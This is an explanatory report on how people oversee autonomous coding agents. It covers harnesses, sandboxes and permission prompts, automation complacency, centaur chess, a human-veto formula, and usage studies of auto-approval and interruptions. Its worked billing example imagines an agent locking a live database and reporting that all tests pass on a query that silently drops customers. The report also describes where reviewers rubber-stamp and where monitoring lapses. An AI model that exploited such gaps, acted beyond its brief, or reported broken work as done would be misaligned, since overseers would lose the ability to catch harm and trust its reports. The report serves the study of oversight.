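# Human oversight of autonomous coding agents: who should judge whether the work is done and safe

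## How coding agents work and where a person can step in

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a software task complete. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. With an agent, the programmer describes a goal in a sentence or two, perhaps does something else for a while, and comes back to a change that looks finished.

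People still have to judge whether the work is finished as intended and whether the agent's actions and code will cause harm. This is usually called human oversight, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. But Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) point out in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that such rules assume oversight is feasible without examining how people actually do it.

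### The agent loop

A coding agent consists of a model, which produces only text, and a harness, an ordinary program that does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's Codex. When the user types a request, the harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of this to the model. The model returns either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single action on the agent's environment, such as running a command or editing a file. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a closing message.

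The model acts only through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to stop it. The harness can pause and ask a person. It can also run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents them from reading, writing or connecting to anything outside it without further approval. This protection may have gaps. For example, the Codex sandbox covers the tool that runs commands, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

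The model decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session runs until "Claude judges it has completed the task" or needs more context. The basic loop doesn't compare the result with what the user had in mind unless somebody has supplied a test that does. A single request may set off hundreds of tool calls before the model stops. Because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness replaces earlier conversation with a summary in a long session. Detailed instructions from the beginning can get lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. These could include a warning in the first message to leave the live database alone. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file.

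### Seven points at which a person can decide

Suppose a company's billing service has a page that lists what each customer owes. The page takes eight seconds to load because of one slow database query, and a programmer asks an agent to speed it up. The task is ordinary, and a person can step in at seven points.

The first place a person can step in is the request itself. "Make the billing page faster" doesn't say that the totals must stay exactly the same, or that customers must be able to pay while the work goes on. A colleague would probably infer both. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 could not count on an agent to do so, and they often did not know in advance how much they had to spell out. A measurable target, such as "under half a second, with identical totals", gives the agent something to test against. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*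 also recommends this, because the more quantitative the checks are, the more easily the model can verify its own work.

The agent can then make a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores the code and proposes an approach without editing anything. Suppose it proposes either adding an index, a lookup structure that saves the database from reading the whole table, or storing the computed totals and reusing them for an hour. Anyone who knows billing will reject stored totals, because a customer who has just paid would still see the debt and might pay again. That decision takes a minute and requires no reading of code. But it helps only as far as the agent follows the plan, and several of the interviewed developers simply assumed that it had.

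Once the agent starts work, the third point where a person can step in is the single tool call. A permission prompt may stop the agent until someone approves or refuses the call. If the agent asks to run the command that builds the index, the person needs to check whether it names the test database or the live one. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an ordinary index build blocks all changes to the table until it finishes. On a large table of invoices, that could keep the company from recording new invoices for several minutes. A person who notices the wrong name prevents this outage, but the command may arrive after forty harmless ones that look much like it. An experiment with 1,053 testers has examined how people handle such prompts. By default, recent versions of Claude Code use a classifier, a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable, to review most actions in the background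 instead of asking a person. Developers differ in how much freedom they grant beyond that.

The fourth point is the finished change. The agent reports that the query now takes a fifth of a second and that all tests pass. Suppose its rewritten query also leaves out every customer who has never received a refund. The tests still pass because every customer in the test data has had a refund. To find the error, somebody would have to read the new query closely or compare old and new totals on real accounts. The interviewed developers discussed review after the fact more than any other form of oversight, and many of them took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They relied on tests because code that someone else wrote is slow to read, agents produce a lot of it, and after each fix the reader has to go through the whole change again in case the agent altered something else.

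If the programmer is satisfied, the change becomes a pull request, a proposed set of code changes submitted for review. A maintainer, who is responsible for what goes into the project, then decides whether to merge it into the shared codebase. This fifth decision is broader than the fourth because the maintainer has to judge both whether the query works and whether the team can maintain it, since somebody will need to change it next year.

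Merged code does not necessarily reach customers immediately. The sixth decision is when to release it and to whom. The company could switch everyone to the new query the night before it sends the monthly invoices, or it could try the query on one account in a hundred during a quiet week and compare the new totals with the old ones. The trial would produce evidence that was not available at any earlier point, because it runs the code on real accounts, including the ones without refunds.

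The last step is the rollback, the return to the previous version. It depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, which is hard in this case because the page is fast and shows no error. A rollback also doesn't undo everything. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse the edits, but Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. The company can put the old query back in minutes, but it will need much longer to work out which customers it failed to bill.

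### Done, safe, and the two ways a reviewer can be wrong

A task is done when the change does what was wanted and is acceptable to the people who must rely on and maintain it. It is safe when neither the agent's actions nor the resulting code causes unacceptable harm, whether or not the task is done. The two often go together, as with the query that drops customers, which is neither done nor safe.

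An agent can finish a task unsafely, or work safely without finishing it. If the agent builds the right index on the live database in the middle of the day, the page ends up fast, the totals are correct and the maintainers have nothing to object to, but the company cannot issue invoices for ten minutes. The agent's action caused the harm and left no trace of it in the code, so a reviewer who looked only at the finished change would have good reason to approve it. In the opposite case, the agent works on a test copy and builds an index on a column that the query never uses. This harms nobody, but the page still takes eight seconds. A person who guards only against damage would let this useless change through.

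Two measures describe how well a reviewer, human or machine, does this job. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions or defects that the reviewer stops. The other measure is how often the reviewer makes a false refusal, which means rejecting an acceptable action or change. Neither measure is enough alone, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate and one who approves everything makes no false refusals.

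Because harmful tool calls are rare, the trade-off between stopping them and allowing harmless ones is worse than it looks. If 10 of 1,010 calls are harmful, a reviewer who catches 80% of the harmful calls and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest will stop 8 harmful calls and 50 harmless ones. Two harmful calls get through, and only about one refusal in seven is warranted. A programmer who receives these refusals could easily conclude that they are noise.

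### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" come partly from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command (a human in the loop) from weapons that select targets and fire by themselves while a human can override them (a human on the loop). *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the distinction more precise by defining it in terms of cause and effect. When a person is in the loop, the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. When a person is on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can step in to change or prevent the result.

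By this test, a programmer who must approve each tool call is in the loop, and so is a maintainer who must approve every merge. A programmer who watches the agent work, ready to interrupt it, is on the loop. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running call, but a correction typed without stopping the agent reaches the model only after the current calls have finished, which is late if one of them is the index build. Few people seem to watch their agents work. The developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely did. They mostly gave their agents small tasks, so people who supervise longer runs may behave differently, and 12 of the 17 worked at one company.

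A third arrangement is for a person to inspect the work afterwards. A programmer who reads the finished change before the merge can still keep it from reaching customers, but someone who reads last week's logs can only influence what the agent does next. Baum and Laux class reviewing logs in this way as a delayed form of being on the loop, and they add a form in which a person sets limits before the system runs. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The equivalent in the billing service would be to give the agent no password for the live database.

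Other writers use these terms differently. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, uses "on the loop" for people who improve the agent's harness (its specifications, checks and guidance) instead of correcting its output. Here, the phrase means watching the agent with the power to interrupt it.

Putting a person in one of these positions does not guarantee that they will judge the work. Someone whose approval is required can simply approve everything. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough.

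### Automation complacency

People tend to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and it predates coding agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined process plants and aircraft cockpits where a machine did the routine work and a person handled the rest. She observed that designers automated the job because they thought the operator unreliable, then left the same operator to watch the machine. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and operators stop checking a machine that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The skills they would need in an emergency also fade from lack of use. Bainbridge called the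 monitor's task "impossible" where a computer decides faster and on more information than a person can. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, which the faulty billing query does not do.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, and studied what happened when it failed. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working out a solution to passively following one. The loss also depended on how much control the operator kept. Kaber and Endsley (1997) listed accepting or rejecting a computer's actions among the roles to which people are ill-suited, and answering a coding agent's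 permission prompts fits that description. But a 2014 analysis of 18 studies, summarised in *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), found that more automation also improved performance and reduced workload, while awareness and manual skill declined.

Some of the behaviour found in control rooms also seems to occur among programmers. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first, then leaving it alone once it was clearly doing a good job. Another would give an agent a task, do something else and come back only to look at the result. These are recollections from a small group, but they fit what Bainbridge described.

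A plant operator often has to act within minutes or seconds, while a person overseeing a coding agent can have more time. This difference may matter a great deal, since Bainbridge ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. In the billing example, the permission prompt is most like the control room, because it is one decision in a long series and the agent is waiting. The maintainer has more time but is still judging someone else's solution. At the request and the plan, the programmer has both the time and a reason to think the problem through. If the older research applies to coding agents, human judgement should improve the outcome more at some of the seven points than at others, but which ones is an empirical question.

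## Centaur chess and the claim that software is in the same phase

How much a person can add to a machine's work depends partly on how good the machine is, and in chess people have watched this change over several decades. Chess players call a team of a human and a machine a "centaur", and it is meant to play better than either alone. In February 2026 the head of Anthropic said software engineering was in its centaur phase, which might be short. The evidence from chess is thinner than the popular story suggests, and it applies to only part of what people do for a coding agent.

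### Advanced chess and the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he played Veselin Topalov in a match where each had a PC running a chess program, a format they called "advanced chess". Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the program guarded him against tactical blunders and left him free to think about strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov's explanation was that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

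In 2005 the website Playchess.com ran a "freestyle" tournament open to anyone, with any mix of people and computers. By Kasparov's account, human-machine teams beat even the strongest computers, and a supercomputer built for chess was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs with three computers, and Kasparov credited their skill in directing the machines to look deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

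This is a lot to conclude from one tournament. The amateurs may well have won because of their process, but Kasparov offered no comparison in which only the process differed.

### Did the teams play better than computers?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the moves of freestyle teams and computers instead of their results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) covers 850 performances from the eight main freestyle events of 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers playing alone. About half of the computer performances came from world computer competitions and half from CEGT, which runs long matches between chess programs. Regan used Stockfish 4, a newer program, to assess every move. Freestyle teams made up half the sample, so they would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places if they had played as well as the computers.

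The teams did far better than that when ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, taking 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They fell just short of an even split when ranked by average error, which is how much worse their moves were on average than the best available.

The two rankings can differ because move-matching ignores the size of a mistake. For example, a team that matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses half a pawn's worth of advantage on each of the other 30 would have an average error of 0.15 pawns. A computer that matches 60 moves but loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 40 would have an average error of 0.04 pawns.

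Both measures are also biased. Move-matching gives higher scores to play that resembles the assessing program's. Regan's earlier version of the study used the program Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had consulted older versions of Rybka, which could have inflated their scores. Using Stockfish 4 reduces this problem, since only an ancestor of it existed at the time. Some bias may remain, because a team that plays the moves several programs agree on will probably match a later program too.

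Average error may be unfair to the teams. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did, so it could rate a good move as an error because it had not searched deeply enough. The teams' shortfall is also due to the low errors of the CEGT programs, which had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move.

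Together, the two measures suggest that the teams of 2005 to 2008 were about as good as the best computers and perhaps somewhat better, though neither measure counts wins. People usually draw a stronger conclusion from Kasparov's essay.

### What is left for a person to add

Centaurs still compete in correspondence chess, where players have days to choose a move and the international federation allows them to use computers. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship and described in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how hard winning had become. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses, while Edwards had only two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end without anyone winning a game.

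Edwards used to win by research. In a 2017 game he played a new move, prepared long before, that seemed to lose a piece until you looked several moves further. He called it "human inspired and computer confirmed". Then programs based on neural networks arrived, and such chances became rare. In the championship final he had a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn down the board. He needed 37 moves to get the pawn to its second stop. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for the opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else and drew anyway, after 119 moves. Edwards thinks such slow manoeuvring may be the main hope people have left.

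These draws don't prove that people add nothing. Everyone in the event has similar programs, so a draw may only mean that the two people added about the same amount. Measuring how much a person adds would require matches between centaurs and unattended programs on the same hardware. *Nothing to Check* (2026), an essay in a venture-capital newsletter, dates the end of the centaur era to about 2017, when programs alone began to beat the teams, but it cites no results. The usual account of how centaur chess ended is plausible, especially given what Edwards reports, but the evidence for it here is not strong.

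### Amodei's claim and the replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said software engineering is in a "centaur phase" that may be "very brief", according to Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley*. According to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he cited chess as the precedent, saying that 15 to 20 years ago a person checking a computer's moves could beat any human or computer alone, but that computers no longer need that help. Regan's data from that period are more equivocal.

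In May, Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and that part will grow to fill their time, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, which could cause unusual disruption. The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture* quotes him as saying that automation "eventually" gets close to 100%. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so he has an interest in the prediction, but he also has a close view of the work, since Claude now writes almost all of the company's code.

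Programmers who replied to him on Slashdot disagreed as much about what coding models can do now as about the future. One said they corrected Claude every five minutes, while another said they had moved whole projects from one programming language to another in an evening. These anecdotes are about models that are already out of date, and we can't infer from them how long the phase will last.

Other replies question the comparison. In *Software's Centaur Era*, Marmorstein (2026) imagines a morning in 2030 when the narrator asks an AI to keep making money. The narrator considers steering it towards a problem that seems important, but resists because any human contribution would lower the expected return. This is satire, but it is what the chess precedent implies if it applies to all knowledge work. In *Deep Blue*, Pal (2026) suggests that programmers can take less comfort from chess, because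 people still watch humans play it as a sport but mostly want software for what it does.

Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, is more concerned with whether the human or the machine is in charge. The writer Cory Doctorow uses "reverse centaur" for a person who serves as an appendage to a machine. Blodgett, a programmer, finds AI tools pleasant only when the human directs them. Someone who approves an agent's commands all day, at the agent's pace, seems closer to Doctorow's reverse centaur than to Kasparov's centaur.

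*Nothing to Check* proposes that such phases last long where a person can spell out and check the machine's work, as in chess or driving, and end quickly where skill is mostly intuition, as in Go. If so, the phase should last long in software, which people can read and test. But the division looks doubtful, since Kasparov wrote that playing chess well also takes a strong measure of intuition. And even where people can check the machine's work, they help only if they are right often enough when they overrule it.

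### When a human veto helps

How often is enough can be worked out. Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability *a*, and a person reviews each answer and may overrule it. The person fixes a share *c* of the AI's errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. The AI is wrong with probability 1 − *a*, so the review adds *c*(1 − *a*) to the share of right answers and takes away *fa*. The team is right with probability

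*a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *fa*,

which is better than the AI alone only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *fa*.

Take a reviewer who fixes 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers. Over 10,000 decisions, the results depend heavily on how good the AI already is:

| AI alone is right | Errors fixed | Correct answers spoiled | Team is right | Largest *f* that does no net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (70%) | 1,200 | 350 | 7,850 (78.5%) | 17% |
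| 9,000 (90%) | 400 | 450 | 8,950 (89.5%) | 4.4% |
| 9,900 (99%) | 40 | 495 | 9,445 (94.5%) | 0.4% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Once the AI is right more than about 89% of the time, the reviewer does more harm than good. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the reviewer would do net harm by spoiling more than about one correct answer in 250. Something like this probably happened in chess as the programs improved.

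The figures of 40% and 5% are invented and unlikely to stay constant. Automation complacency would lower *c* as the AI gets better, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. The experiment with 1,053 testers measured the catch rate for permission prompts.

For coding agents, though, the formula can undervalue the reviewer. It counts a wrongly refused answer as lost, but a programmer who refuses a harmless command may lose only a minute while the agent proposes another. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the last row, the reviewer spoils about 12 correct answers for each error they fix, so the review is still worthwhile if an error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a spoiled answer (leaving aside the reviewer's time). Deleting a company's live database does far more harm than 12 unnecessary refusals. A veto that lowers the share of right answers can therefore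 still be worth keeping as protection against rare and severe harm.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Researchers outside chess have also tested teams of people and AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

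On average, the teams did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the stronger partner alone.

Results varied widely around the average, depending most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this is mostly evidence about people who can overrule a machine.

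Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that shows both outcomes. The AI was right 73% of the time in each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's advice, still below the AI's own accuracy. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with advice. The formula above implies that they corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors on birds and rejected at least 5% of its correct answers on hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

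The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose among fixed options, teams scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two. When they created something, such as text or an image, teams scored 0.19 higher. Only 34 of the 370 measurements came from creation tasks, and that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Approving or refusing a tool call is a choice among fixed options, while writing a request or working out a plan is more like creation. Few of these experiments resemble software work, however, and all of them predate today's coding agents. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence did not significantly change how teams performed.

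Later work is somewhat more hopeful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback. Teams that received it did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (0.12), and teams without it did worse (−0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

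The contrast was sharper when people also saw the AI's explanations. The estimate was 0.30 with feedback, though still uncertain, and −0.31 without it. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so another difference between them may explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues also note that late or noisy feedback makes learning harder. Programmers may well face that problem, because an approved change can fail weeks later or, like the billing query, without anyone noticing.

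### What chess fixes and software leaves open

All of this concerns how well people judge answers against a standard somebody has already set. In chess, the rules set it. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, Kasparov told the economist Tyler Cowen that any game covers only a limited area of human intelligence because it ends in a win or a loss.

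Software has no such rule. Hour-old totals would be a mistake on the billing page but might be fine in an internal report. A stronger model could write either version faster, but whether the delay is acceptable depends on what the company and its customers will put up with. Laurie Voss, quoted in Willison (2026), expects the cost of writing, reviewing and running code to collapse, leaving people to find out what others want and define it precisely.

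The veto formula doesn't apply to someone who is deciding what they want, because their decision determines the right answer. They can still express that decision badly or change their mind when they see the result. But the programmer is often someone else. A programmer who guesses what customers would like is making a prediction, and an AI that has read every complaint might make a better one. In that case the programmer is a reviewer again, and the formula applies.

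People may also have information that the agent lacks. Kasparov pointed out that in chess both players can see all the relevant information at all times. A coding agent, however, may have no record that the largest customer always pays on the last day of the month, and a programmer who knows this can correct a much more capable model. This advantage lasts only until somebody writes the fact down where the agent can read it.

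Safety involves both questions of fact and decisions that belong to the company. A machine may come to predict more reliably than a person whether a command will lock the live database, but it is for the company to decide how long it can go without issuing invoices. The chess history is therefore a warning about relying on people to screen tool calls or search finished code for errors, because a better machine can overtake them at those tasks. It has little bearing on the request, or on the parts of the plan that settle what the software is for. Usage records give some idea of how often people still make those decisions themselves.

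## How much autonomy developers grant and which decisions they keep

Programmers now leave most of the detailed work to the agent but still make many of the decisions about what it should build. Usage records, interviews and observation all suggest this, though none of them shows whether this division of work prevents harm. Describing the division requires a way to grade autonomy, and the two main ways measure different things.

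### Grading the function or grading the person's role

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, which gave the whole system a single rating. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A system can therefore have a high level of automation for gathering information and a low level for deciding.

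*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for pieces of it. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every step. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that companies build for themselves,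 has adopted the five levels.

In the example of the slow billing page, the agent reads the code and finds the slow query, so the first two functions are almost fully automated. It proposes an index or stored totals and the programmer picks the index, so automation of the decision is fairly low. Automation of execution depends on the settings. It is moderate if the programmer approves each command and high if the agent runs commands without asking.

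The session is harder to place on Feng and colleagues' scale. The programmer acts as a consultant when choosing the index, but also approves every action in advance, which Feng and colleagues list as a control for operators, the lowest level. If the programmer turns off the approval prompts, the session moves up the scale but doesn't reach the top level, observer, because the programmer can still type a correction partway through, which an observer can't do. The four functions better describe someone who keeps control of the plan but hands over its execution.

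An essay on STS Roundtable objects that one-dimensional scales only represent cases where more automation means less human control. The objection is fair for coding agents, because a programmer who sets an exact target and confines the agent to a sandbox may control the outcome better than one who clicks through forty prompts. The scale of roles is more useful for identifying where a person's role could become a formality. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping".

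### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how Claude Code users changed their settings and habits as they gained experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, with no manual approval of any action. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.)

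The two trends conflict only if an interruption is a sign of distrust. A programmer who gets a permission prompt can refuse it, so rarely needs to interrupt. Without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so people who switch to auto-approval will probably interrupt more even if they object to the same things as before.

The switch is unlikely to explain the whole rise, however. Suppose each kind of session has a fixed interruption rate and only the mix changes, from 20% auto-approved to 40%. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with prompts and 21% in sessions without:

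0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%, and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

This assumes that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Even so, a gap that wide seems implausible, and experienced users probably differ in other ways too. Anthropic suggests that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, or may know better when to step in.

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. It is some evidence that people are watching, but it doesn't show that they stop the right things. A user who interrupted 9% of turns at random would produce the same figure and catch about 9% of the harmful turns. Anthropic did not count the harmful turns that nobody interrupted, so we can't calculate what share users caught.

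Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The common reasons listed don't include stopping a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have done so.

The agent also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. This kind of oversight is promising because nobody has to be watching, but it works only when the model detects its own uncertainty. The rewritten billing query, which silently dropped customers, would probably not have prompted a question. Anthropic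 cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic found that its own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company concluded from these figures and the length of the longest turns that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Claude rated those sessions on whether the task was finished, so the conclusion may hold for finishing tasks but not necessarily for working safely.

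All these records come from a product that asked for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that approval by a model is now the default, so we can no longer infer from an automatically approved session that the user chose automatic approval.

### Who decides what to build

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language-model classifier read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It separated planning decisions, which settle the goal, the approach and what counts as done, from execution decisions, such as which files to edit and which commands to run. It then credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

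On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Each prompt led to around 10 actions. That number rose to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and fell to about eight when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

The 70% is an average over all planning decisions, so people might settle what counts as done much more or much less often than that. Trivial and crucial decisions also count equally toward it, so a programmer in the billing session could make seven out of ten planning decisions and still leave the agent to decide that hour-old totals are acceptable. And a classifier that reads a transcript may miss a decision that neither side put into words. In the billing session, for example, nobody decided to leave out customers without refunds, but the way the agent wrote the query excluded them.

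Anthropic also examined whether the user's expertise matters. Claude rated each user from novice to expert at the task in hand, based on how precisely they framed directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude tended to correct the other. The rating reflects knowledge of the task rather than programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at that task. Experts' prompts each led to about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices' prompts.

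Users rated intermediate or higher also succeeded more often than novices. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit (a saved set of code changes) or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for the other groups. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. Occupation mattered less than expertise, as people in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and others in about 26%.

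Knowing what you want probably helps, but part of the gap could arise because the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as evidence of success. Anthropic raises a similar problem with managers, who had the highest verified success rate of any large group, perhaps because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

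Most sessions succeeded at least partially, including 77% of novices' sessions and 91% to 92% of those by intermediate users and above, so a low rate of verified success does not mean that the other sessions failed. For oversight, the more important problem is that faulty work can count as a verified success. The faulty billing query passed its tests, so its session would count as one if the programmer committed the code. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The stakes may also be rising, since sessions spent deploying, running and monitoring software grew from 14% to 21% of the total over the seven months.

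### What developers do outside the transcript

Transcripts record what people type, but much of oversight is reading, which interviews can partly capture. Dhanorkar and colleagues sorted what the 17 developers they interviewed did into four kinds of work: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The first two take place before the agent changes anything. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others wrote the core of a solution themselves and let the agent fill in the rest, or cut a task into pieces small enough to test separately. But another used the default settings and had hardly looked at the other options.

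Developers rarely monitored agents during a run. They noticed trouble mostly from crude signs, such as a run taking too long. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If this is common, the interruptions in Anthropic's records may often show developers giving up on a failed request rather than correcting the agent in time.

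Besides trusting plans and passing tests, these developers took shortcuts in review by skimming the agent's output and explanations for anything odd and by deferring to the agent on technology they did not know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, which is reasonable unless both agents make the same mistake.

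Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) report more reassuring findings in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. ("Vibe coding" means trusting the AI without looking closely at the code.) Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the 13 carefully reviewed every change. Two had plans of more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once.

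All nine were working within their own expertise. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read the code, though they watched what the program did and sometimes refused to let the agent install extra software. The thirteenth wrote the code himself. Thirteen people are too few to support strong conclusions, but the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues also suggest that developers check the code least where they know least. This is understandable, since reading code in an unfamiliar language takes a long time and may reveal little. But it makes a person's approval least informative where an independent check might be most useful.

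The survey by Huang and colleagues also shows which work people would rather keep. They counted how many respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task:

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Deployment and its infrastructure | 3 | 8 |
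| Business logic and domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Security-critical code | 2 | 5 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

This fits the split between planning and execution in Anthropic's records. Some people are reluctant to delegate because the agent performs badly, and others because they want to remain responsible. Only the first reason should weaken as models improve. The answers date from August to October 2025 and agents have improved since, so some of the reluctance has probably weakened already. Each row omits respondents who said nothing about that task, and the small counts are only suggestive.

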